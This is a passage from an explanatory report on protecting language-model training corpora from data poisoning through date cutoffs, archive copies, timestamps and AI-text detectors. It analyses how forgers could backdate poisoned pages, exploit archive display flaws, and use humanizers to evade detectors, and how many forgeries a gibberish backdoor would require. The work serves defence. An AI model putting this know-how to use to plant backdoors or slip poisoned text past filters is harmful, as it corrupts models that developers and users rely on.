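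Books from before the web are harder to protect. Their declared date usually comes from the imprint, which is the publisher, place and year printed in the book. A cataloguer who trusts a false imprint passes the false date on. Capture dates are almost useless, because libraries scanned nearly all old books recently. A filter that required a digital copy from before 1931 would reject every book in talkie's corpus.

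The developer has to rely on the library instead. A scan of a volume that Harvard has held for a century is hard to fake, but on a site where anyone can upload scans, the imprint is only the uploader's claim. Forging a convincing old book would take a lot of work, though, and an attacker could distribute poison much more easily through a web page.

### Changing what an archive displays

A web archive usually stores a page's text, images and scripts as separate files, often from several domains, and assembles them when a reader opens the page. If a file is missing, or the page fetches something from the live web, whoever now owns the relevant domain may be able to change what the reader sees.

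In *Rewriting History*, Lerner, Kohno and Roesner describe a 2017 demonstration on the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public viewer for old pages. They bought an unowned domain that had supplied part of reuters.com in 2011, used it to replace text and images in the archived 2011 page for everyone who viewed it, and then switched the attack off. Most of their attacks changed only the display, not the stored record, but one type could fill gaps in the archive's database with new content. The Wayback Machine's team responded by telling browsers not to load live content into old pages and by adding a feature that shows when the archive captured each part of a page.

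These fixes did not solve the whole problem. Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025), in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, tested eight archives and found that at seven, including the Wayback Machine, a site owner who prepared a page before it was saved could later change what the saved copy displayed. They contacted all the archives in April 2025. By the time the paper came out, Perma.cc had released several patches and the Internet Archive was discussing possible defences with the researchers.

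This is a smaller danger for most training corpora than it sounds. Developers who use Common Crawl extract text from the stored HTML without opening each page in a browser, so they never collect a change that appears only on display. A developer who instead saves old pages as they appear on an archive's website could end up with text from this year and a capture date from 2011.

### When the archive itself changes a copy

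Whether a capture date can be trusted also depends on the archive's operator. Kirchner and colleagues could change saved pages in every archive they tested except Archive.today, which removes all scripts from the pages it saves. But in February 2026, Wikipedia editors found evidence that Archive.today's operator had altered some of its saved pages.

The operator was in a dispute with a blogger. Mitchsavl (2026), in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, reports that the blogger's name had replaced an alias the operator used on some archived pages. The apparent aim, according to Heise's *Hundreds of thousands of links*, was to discredit the blogger. Two days after the evidence emerged, English Wikipedia's editors decided to remove almost 700,000 links to the site.

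In the discussion below Mitchsavl's article, one editor objected that this was a single known case in unusual circumstances, which is a reasonable point about how often it happens. But an outsider can detect such a change only by comparing the page with another copy, and many of the pages existed in no other archive.

Others had warned about this earlier. WS-DL's *Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (2017) gives an example, apparently constructed for illustration, of a private archive's July 2017 copy of a NASA page about carbon dioxide whose content had changed by October. DSHR's Blog (2017) describes a conference talk on seven ways an attacker might change or destroy a web archive's content, or mislead its readers.

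Outsiders can also break into web archives. In October 2024, attackers stole 31 million login records from the Internet Archive, the largest web archive, and defaced its home page. The breach isn't evidence that anyone altered a stored page.

### Which filters fail

The table shows how each forgery affects the three kinds of date filter, assuming the forger is careful to mention nothing later than the cutoff.

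| Forgery | Assumption it breaks | Declared dates | Capture dates | Inferred dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New page with a false date | Publishers state dates honestly | Fails | Works | Fails |
| New text on an old page or domain | Everything at an address is equally old | Fails | Works if the date belongs to the copy used | Fails |
| File or code history with false dates | The contributor's clock was right | Fails | Works if somebody else recorded the file's arrival | Fails |
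| Scan with a false imprint | The title page is genuine | Fails | Rejects it, along with genuine old books | Fails |
| Archived page that displays later text | The display matches the stored copy | Fails | Works only on the stored copy | Fails |
| Stored copy altered by the archive | The archive keeps its copies unchanged | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Inferring dates works poorly against careful forgeries but still exposes careless ones. If Wright had left in the 2016 citation, a simple search for years after the document's claimed date would have found it.

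These entries are inferences from how the filters work. Graf and colleagues ran planted text through quality filters but not date filters, and in the audit by El Lahib and colleagues nobody was trying to deceive the search engines. A direct test would add backdated pages to a crawl and count how many each date filter let through.

### Who a cutoff keeps out

The best case for a date filter is a collection that somebody captured before the cutoff T and has stored ever since. The argument that it excludes a particular attacker has three premises:

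1. Every document in the collection was already there before T.
2. Nobody has changed the collection since.
3. The attacker published nothing before T.
4. Therefore none of the attacker's text is in the collection.

The first premise is true of a stored snapshot with an accurate date. It is false of a list of web addresses, however old, because the content at those addresses can change, as Carlini and colleagues showed. It is also false of a recent crawl filtered by declared date, since anyone can put an old date on a new page.

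The second premise holds only if nobody who has held the data has altered it, including whoever runs the server from which the developer downloads it. Archive.today shows that this premise can fail. An attacker who can alter stored copies doesn't need to forge dates, because the altered text keeps the original's real capture date.

A developer can gather evidence for the first two premises but has almost no way to check the third. With a cutoff at the end of 2022, a poisoned page published in 2021 passes every date filter. Its declared date is true, a crawler may well have saved it that year, and it mentions nothing from after that year. Its author didn't need to forge anything or even know that anyone would use a cutoff.

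A cutoff therefore protects only against people who act after it, but this can still help a lot. A snapshot from 2022 contains nothing from Poison Fountain, which became public in 2026, and none of the 3.6 million articles that the Pravda network published in 2024. An earlier cutoff excludes more potential attackers. A genuine snapshot from 2013 is probably free of deliberate poison, whereas one from 2022 covers several years in which somebody might have tried to plant some.

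Kirchner and colleagues demonstrated an attack that can make early preparation more useful to an attacker. An attacker who prepared a page before T might be able to choose after T what its archived copy displays. A developer who trains on the displayed text would then be training on poison chosen after T with a capture date before T, even though the archive's stored record of the page had not changed.

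### How many forgeries an attacker needs

If a developer accepts recent documents that merely appear to be old, protection depends on how many forgeries the developer's checks catch. When they catch a share c of forged documents, an attacker who needs 250 in the corpus, as for a gibberish backdoor, has to submit about

N = 250/(1 − c)

If a check catches 99% of an attacker's documents, the attacker must submit 25,000 to get an average of 250 through. If it catches 99.9%, the attacker must submit 250,000. These catch rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the catch rate, c, for any real check. At 99%, an attacker who submitted 25,000 documents would have only about an even chance of getting 250 or more through. Submitting about 28,000 would raise that chance to roughly 97%.

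The formula leaves out the rest of the pipeline. If only a share s of the documents that pass the date check also pass the quality filters, the attacker needs 250/((1 − c)s) documents. Graf and colleagues measured a pass rate of 5.5% for pages with planted comments. At that rate, the 25,000 would become about 455,000 and the 250,000 about 4.5 million. An attacker who writes whole pages can probably get more than 5.5% of them through by testing them against public filters first. Graf and colleagues consider 100,000 to 1 million attempts feasible with automated posting.

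The formula also assumes that each forgery passes or fails independently. A check that detects a feature the forgeries share may catch all 25,000, but if the attacker finds a kind of date that the check never flags, they may all pass, in which case 250 would have been enough.

Finally, the formula assumes that the developer ignores what the check catches. At a 99% catch rate, the developer would have some 24,750 rejected forgeries to examine, and so many false dates from related sites would be hard to explain as honest mistakes. The developer could then search the accepted documents for the same features. An attacker could reduce this risk by spreading the pages over many sites and months.

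A filter that accepts declared dates without checking them has a c of zero against a competent forger, so 250 backdated documents are enough. A snapshot captured before T and kept unchanged has a c of 1 against anyone who starts later, so no number of forgeries is enough. Raising c from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the number of documents an attacker needs by ten, but the attacker can generate the extra pages with a language model for little money.

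### Whether forging dates is worth the trouble

Attackers arguably have little reason to forge dates at the moment. Most developers want recent text, so a poisoner can publish a page today under today's date and wait for the next crawl. The web pages in Dolma 3, for instance, came from snapshots up to December 2024, and its developers did not exclude new pages, so backdating a page would not have helped get it into that corpus.

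This is a good argument about present risk, and it fits the known poisoning campaigns, since neither Poison Fountain nor the Pravda network appears to depend on false dates. It is a weaker reason to trust declared dates in future. Adding a false date to a web page takes almost no effort, and the page remains just as useful against developers who don't filter by date, so an attacker might add one in case other developers do.

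The incentive to forge dates would grow if large developers trained only on text from before 2022 or gave it extra weight. It would also grow if the developer of an important model used only old text because it considered that text safe. Backdating would then give attackers access to a valuable target, and they would probably adapt to each new check, as Wright did when he moved to formats with less metadata.

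The first people to forge dates for training corpora might be dishonest sellers rather than poisoners. Companies already advertise books from before 2022 as free of AI text. If buyers pay more for old writing, a seller can make money by putting a 2019 date on text that a chatbot wrote last week.

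## Can a text's age be checked independently?

A buyer who suspects that a seller has put a 2019 date on last week's text needs evidence that the seller doesn't control. The strongest evidence is a trusted timestamp, followed by a copy in a public archive. A trusted timestamp is a cryptographic record that particular content existed by a given time. The wording of the text is weaker evidence, but it is often all the buyer has, because hardly anyone timestamped ordinary web pages and the archives missed many of them.

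### Timestamps

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, contrast computer files with an inventor's laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to slip in an entry later. One substitute for such pages is a service that keeps a dated copy of every document it receives. But the service could read private documents, would need enough storage for all of them, and could conspire with a customer to record a false date.

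Hashes, the short numbers that also protect dataset downloads, solve the first two problems. The customer sends only the document's hash. Anyone who later has the document can recompute the hash and check whether it matches.

To prevent false dates, Haber and Stornetta link each record to the one before it. For request number n, the service signs a certificate:

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ, Lₙ)

Here tₙ is the time, idₙ identifies the customer and yₙ is the document's hash. The link, Lₙ, contains the time, customer ID and hash from the previous request, plus a hash of the previous link. Once the next request has come in, the service also tells this customer whose request it was.

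If the service wanted to help somebody backdate a document to last March, the document's hash would have to appear in the certificate issued just after the false date. Another customer has held that certificate since March, and a sceptic can ask to see it. The conspirators would therefore need a chain of false certificates longer than the sceptic was willing to check. The idea is sound, but it can still fail in its details, and Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* describes an attack on the scheme by colluding participants.

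The internet standard for timestamps, *RFC 3161* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), is simpler and relies on a trusted authority. The authority receives a document's hash, adds the time and signs the result. Under the standard, it may check only the hash's length and must not name the requester in the timestamp, so it can't vouch for what the document says or who wrote it.

If a thief steals the authority's signing key, nobody can trust any timestamp signed with it, because the thief can sign new timestamps with any date. A log of every timestamp the authority issued, or a second timestamp from a different authority, may help separate genuine timestamps from false ones. Keys also have a limited life, so owners need to have old timestamps stamped again. Haber and Stornetta recommend the same precaution for hash functions. If somebody breaks a hash function, all earlier timestamps that used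 it become doubtful unless their owners renewed them in time.

A public ledger removes the need to trust one authority. OpenTimestamps, a free service, uses Bitcoin's blockchain, a public record that many independent computers hold. To stamp many documents at once, a program hashes their hashes in pairs, then repeats the pairing on the results until one hash remains, and only that hash goes into the ledger. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) had already described timestamping with this kind of hash tree. In May 2017 the service's developer, Peter Todd, stamped about 750 million files from the Internet Archive with one Bitcoin transaction, as he explains in *How OpenTimestamps 'Carbon Dated' (almost) The Entire Internet With One Bitcoin Transaction*. Proving that a particular file was among them takes only about 30 hashes,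 because 30 rounds of pairing are enough for a billion files.

Timestamps are therefore cheap, and a good one is very hard to backdate. But it proves only that the document existed by the stated time, and the document can still be false or poisoned. Todd points out that anyone who had known in 2008 that Bitcoin was coming could have prepared fake founding documents with genuine timestamps. Similarly, an attacker who wrote poisoned text before the cutoff could have had it timestamped.

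Nobody can add the missing timestamps now, because stamping a 2012 page today proves only that it existed today. Even Todd's stamps can't show that a file existed before May 2017. They are also inconvenient for web pages, because the Archive stores its captures in large bundles and each stamp covers a whole bundle. Many of the bundles aren't public, so outsiders can't check their stamps. When Mastodon user verpcr later asked about stamping individual captures, Todd replied that there had been no progress. By then, the lookup page for the 2017 stamps had been offline for more than five years.

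Developers can still prepare for later cutoffs. If they expect to want a clean 2026 corpus in 2035, they could timestamp a complete snapshot now. They could then detect any later change to the stored text, even one made by the archive's operator.

### Archive copies

For old web text without a timestamp, the best evidence of its age is usually an archive's copy from before the cutoff. The Wayback Machine has more than a trillion pages, according to SAN's *More than 340 newspapers block the Wayback Machine*. Its January 2011 copy of bitcoin.org helped to discredit the backdated encryption key in the Craig Wright affair. Todd notes that the key doesn't match that copy.

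Agreement between archives is stronger evidence than a single copy, because a forger would have to alter every copy. A Memento aggregator makes this fairly easy to check by listing an address's captures across many archives, as described in *Profiling Web Archive Coverage for Top-Level Domain and Content Language* (2013). *Collecting 16K archived web pages from 17 public web archives* (2019) covers 17 such archives. But two archives are independent only if they made separate captures. The Internet Archive holds a copy of Common Crawl's collection, for example, so the same capture could appear in both. The operator of Archive.today, one of the 17 archives, also later altered some saved pages.

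Combining more kinds of evidence can make a date check easier to fool. SalahEldeen and Nelson (2013), in *Carbon Dating The Web*, built a tool that looked for the first archive capture, the first tweet linking to the page, the server's Last-Modified header and several other records. They tested it on 1,200 pages whose creation dates they had checked by hand. It gave an estimate for 75.9% of the pages and the correct date for 32.8%. *Towards identifying Source credibility on Information Leakage in Digital Gadget Market* (2024), which used the tool to date rumours about new gadgets, reports that it takes the earliest date from any source. That rule is sensible for honest pages, which may have existed for years before an archive found them, but a forger could exploit it because the publisher controls the Last-Modified header and one false early date would override all the other evidence. A check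 against forgery should count only records made by people other than the publisher.

Many correctly dated pages have no early copy in a public archive. Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues (2012), in *How Much of the Web Is Archived?*, drew web addresses from four sources, including search engines and a link-shortening service. Public archives had at least one copy of 35% to 90% of the addresses, depending on the source. No more than 31.3% had been archived more than once a month.

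These figures are old, but more recent work on a narrower part of the web also found large gaps. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, studied 15 crawls of German university websites from 2013 to 2021. Nobody knows how many pages a crawler could have found, so they estimated the number from how much the crawls overlapped. If each crawl captures a share c of the available addresses, and a share α of addresses survives from one year to the next, then the share of one crawl that reappears in another t years later should be:

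f(t) = c × αᵗ

This formula fitted the crawls well, with c = 0.46 and α = 0.73. A typical crawl therefore missed more than half of the addresses, and more than a quarter of addresses were replaced each year. If misses were independent, a page that stayed online for two crawls would have a 29% chance (0.54²) of being missed by both. Crawls that start from the same home pages may keep missing the same remote pages, which would raise the chance.

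Some gaps in the Internet Archive are deliberate. Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026) reports that US publishers are restricting the archive's access to their articles because they fear AI companies will take them from it, although none had confirmed that this had happened. If the restrictions last, developers will find it harder to check the age of local news.

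A missing capture is weak evidence that a page is forged, because the Internet Archive had no record of about 35% of the addresses in C4. Even if every forged page lacks an early capture, its absence multiplies the odds of forgery by only about 2.9 (1/0.35). If one page in 1,000 is forged, the chance that a page with no capture is forged is still only about one in 350.

### Finding text added later

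When an archive has an early and a late copy of a page, a developer can compare them paragraph by paragraph. Paragraphs in the early copy are old, but one that appears only in the late copy may be new, so the developer should give it the later date or drop it. This would remove the lockdown paragraph from the 2010 gardening page and keep the tomato advice. It would also catch later comments on an old article, which matters because Graf and colleagues found that comments usually survive text extraction.

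If the early copy is complete, the developer can train on that. The comparison is still useful for finding attacks. One new paragraph under a recipe looks harmless, but the same paragraph under 5,000 old recipes in one month would suggest a campaign.

The method needs two good copies, which many pages don't have. Two Common Crawl snapshots taken four years apart overlapped by less than 0.4%. Archived copies can also be incomplete. *PixelConfig* (2026) checked live websites and their latest Wayback Machine copies for a piece of Meta's tracking code. The archived copies lacked about 51% of the installations on popular sites and 40% of those on health sites. Ordinary text probably survives better than tracking code, but a paragraph missing from an old copy could still have been on the original page.

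### Clues in the wording

Without an outside record, the developer has to look for signs of the date in the text itself. Anachronism classifiers, like the one the talkie team used, check for words or facts that are too recent. Other models estimate the date directly.

Gunasekaran, Babrich and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Time*, trained a model to identify the decade in which a *New York Times* article was published, using articles from the 1960s to the 2010s. They built it on BERT, an early language model, and training took about ten and a half hours on a cloud service. The model chose the right decade for 82% of articles, compared with about 17% for random guessing. It still scored about 79% after the researchers removed every year mentioned in the articles, so it wasn't relying only on those years. Most of its mistakes were off by one decade.

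If this model assigned an article dated 1968 to the 2010s, the article would be worth checking. But a model that is often wrong by a decade can't distinguish text written in 2021 from text written in 2023, which a developer needs to do to avoid AI text.

Clues in the wording mostly expose careless forgers, because a careful one can leave out every recent name and event. Poisoned text rarely needs to mention them. For example, it might make a false claim about an old car company or pair a trigger with gibberish. Forgers can also run a public dating model on their own text and revise it until the estimate matches the false date. Gunasekaran and colleagues tested only genuine newspaper articles, so the 82% is weak evidence of how the model would perform on text written to deceive it.

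### AI-text detectors

A forger can remove recent names from a text more easily than chatbot style. A document dated 2015 that reads as if a current chatbot wrote it is suspect even when it mentions nothing recent. An AI-text detector can therefore help check dates, although it can't expose a forgery that a person wrote.

The best current detectors are very accurate on fully AI-generated text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested general-purpose models and specialised detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. The general-purpose models received one document and written instructions, with no web access. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One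 of the study's authors works for the company that makes Pangram.

These false-positive rates probably understate the rate on an old web corpus. Desai and colleagues excluded all texts in other languages and any whose human authorship they doubted, including machine-translated spam and web snippets from before 2022 with AI-written summaries added. A training corpus contains plenty of such material.

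The researchers also tested whether dates in the text influenced the models, which matters when the dates may be false. They changed every year in 190 documents to 2026 and ran the models again. For Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, at most four of the 190 verdicts on who wrote the prose changed, about as many as when they repeated the test without changing anything.

That is reassuring, but a forger would do the opposite and put old years into new text. Another result suggests this could work. Opus sometimes classified a text as human on the grounds that it contained a date before 2022. On human-written texts that AI had rewritten or polished, its accuracy was 35.4% when it gave this reason and 80.3% otherwise. The old dates may not have caused all the errors, since some of these texts could have been old writing with only light AI editing, which is hard to detect anyway.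 Still, a developer using a language model to check dates should remove the dates from the text first.

Cost is another obstacle. Desai and colleagues report that checking 1,000 documents costs $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. At the lower price, checking the 3.15 billion web documents selected for Dolma 3 would cost about $85 million if they were of similar length. An open detector costs much less. Visokay and colleagues processed about 30 pages a second with the open version of Pangram, so many copies running in parallel could check a large corpus. However, the open version makes many more mistakes.

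### Error rates on text from before ChatGPT

Nearly every flag that an AI-text detector raises on text from before 2022 is a false alarm, so old text can be used to measure a detector's false-positive rate. Visokay and colleagues set the open Pangram model to a 1% false-positive rate on human-written benchmark texts, but on old web pages its rate was 4.5% for English and 28.5% for mixed-language text. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that the model was reacting to page templates. The commercial version's rate was about 0.01%.

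Smaller tests of commercial detectors had similar results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human texts from before 2022. With only 200 texts, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged none of the original research abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

The rates also depend on what counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested essays submitted in 2022, almost all of them before ChatGPT's release. GPTZero had a very low error rate when the researchers counted only confident verdicts of "AI". The rate rose about tenfold when they also counted less confident verdicts and those of "mixed" authorship.

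Detectors wrongly flag some groups of writers as AI much more often than average. For academic writing from 2018 to 2022 by non-native English speakers, *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports false-positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the detector. Detectors that rely on how predictable each word is had the highest rates. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts an earlier test by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Revising the essays with an AI model made them look more human to the detectors, and the share flagged fell to 11.6%.

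Forgers can exploit this weakness with "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to avoid detection. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram missed 19.4% of AI rewrites of the 2013–2015 abstracts before humanizing and 98.5% afterwards. A detector that catches most ordinary chatbot text may therefore catch almost nothing from a forger who expects the check.

### How many flags are right

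Suppose a developer has a million documents with old dates, of which 1,000 are AI-written forgeries. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will flag 950 of the forgeries and 9,990 of the 999,000 genuine documents. It classifies about 99% of the documents correctly, but fewer than 9% of its 10,940 flags are correct because genuine documents vastly outnumber forgeries.

The table repeats the calculation with measured rates. These rates come from different kinds of text, so the results are only rough.

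| Detector | Recall | False positives | Forgeries flagged | Honest texts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Open Pangram, English web pages | 72% | 4.5% | 720 | 44,955 | 1.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97% | 0.01% | 970 | 100 | 91% |
| Commercial Pangram, humanized forgeries | 1.5% | 0.01% | 15 | 100 | 13% |

Gemini's 91% is uncertain because it depends on a single false positive in 9,687 texts. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be about 0.06%, in which case 63% of the flags would be right.

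A developer who can afford only open detectors could run two and act when both flag a document. Visokay and colleagues also used Binoculars, which works differently from Pangram, and found that the two made nearly independent mistakes on human text. Both flagged only about 0.3% of English-language pages from before 2022. In the example above, about 15% of the joint flags would be right, up from 1.6%, but the pair would miss almost half the forgeries because both detectors would flag only a little over half of the AI texts.

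The result also depends on how common forgeries are. If a seller had forged 100,000 of the million documents, 91% of the flags from the detector in the illustration would be correct. Detectors are therefore much better at showing that a whole collection is suspect than at judging one document from a collection with few forgeries.

### What to do with flagged text

The developer could discard every flagged document, or keep those with a matching archived copy from before the cutoff. A stricter rule would require such a copy for unflagged documents too. The table shows each rule applied to the first illustration, assuming that 35% of honest documents, whether flagged or not, lack an early copy and that no forgery has one.

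| Rule | Honest documents lost | Forgeries kept |
|---|---|---|
| Discard everything flagged | 9,990 | 50 |
| Keep flagged documents that have an early copy | About 3,500 | 50 |
| Require an early copy for every document | About 350,000 | None |

Discarding everything flagged is easy and removes only about 1% of the corpus. For a general web corpus, that loss is small enough that searching archives for each document may not be worth the trouble. But the loss falls mainly on people whose writing the detector misjudges, such as non-native speakers, so a model trained on the rest would learn less from them. Filtering with the open Pangram model would remove more than a quarter of the pages that mix English with another language.

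Checking the archives saves about 6,500 honest documents from being discarded and requires only 10,940 searches. It helps well-known sites most, because archives tend to capture popular sites more often. The detector could therefore flag text on a non-native speaker's small personal site when no archive has a copy to support its date. The same could happen to a local newspaper that blocked the Internet Archive. A developer who also trains on recent text could treat these documents as undated instead of discarding them, and put them through the same checks as new pages.

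If the forger uses a humanizer, the rules that depend on a detector would let 985 of the 1,000 forgeries through at Pangram's measured recall, well above the 250 poisoned documents used to plant a gibberish backdoor. Requiring an early copy of every document would still stop all the forgeries, but it would also discard about 350,000 honest documents that no archive saved in time.
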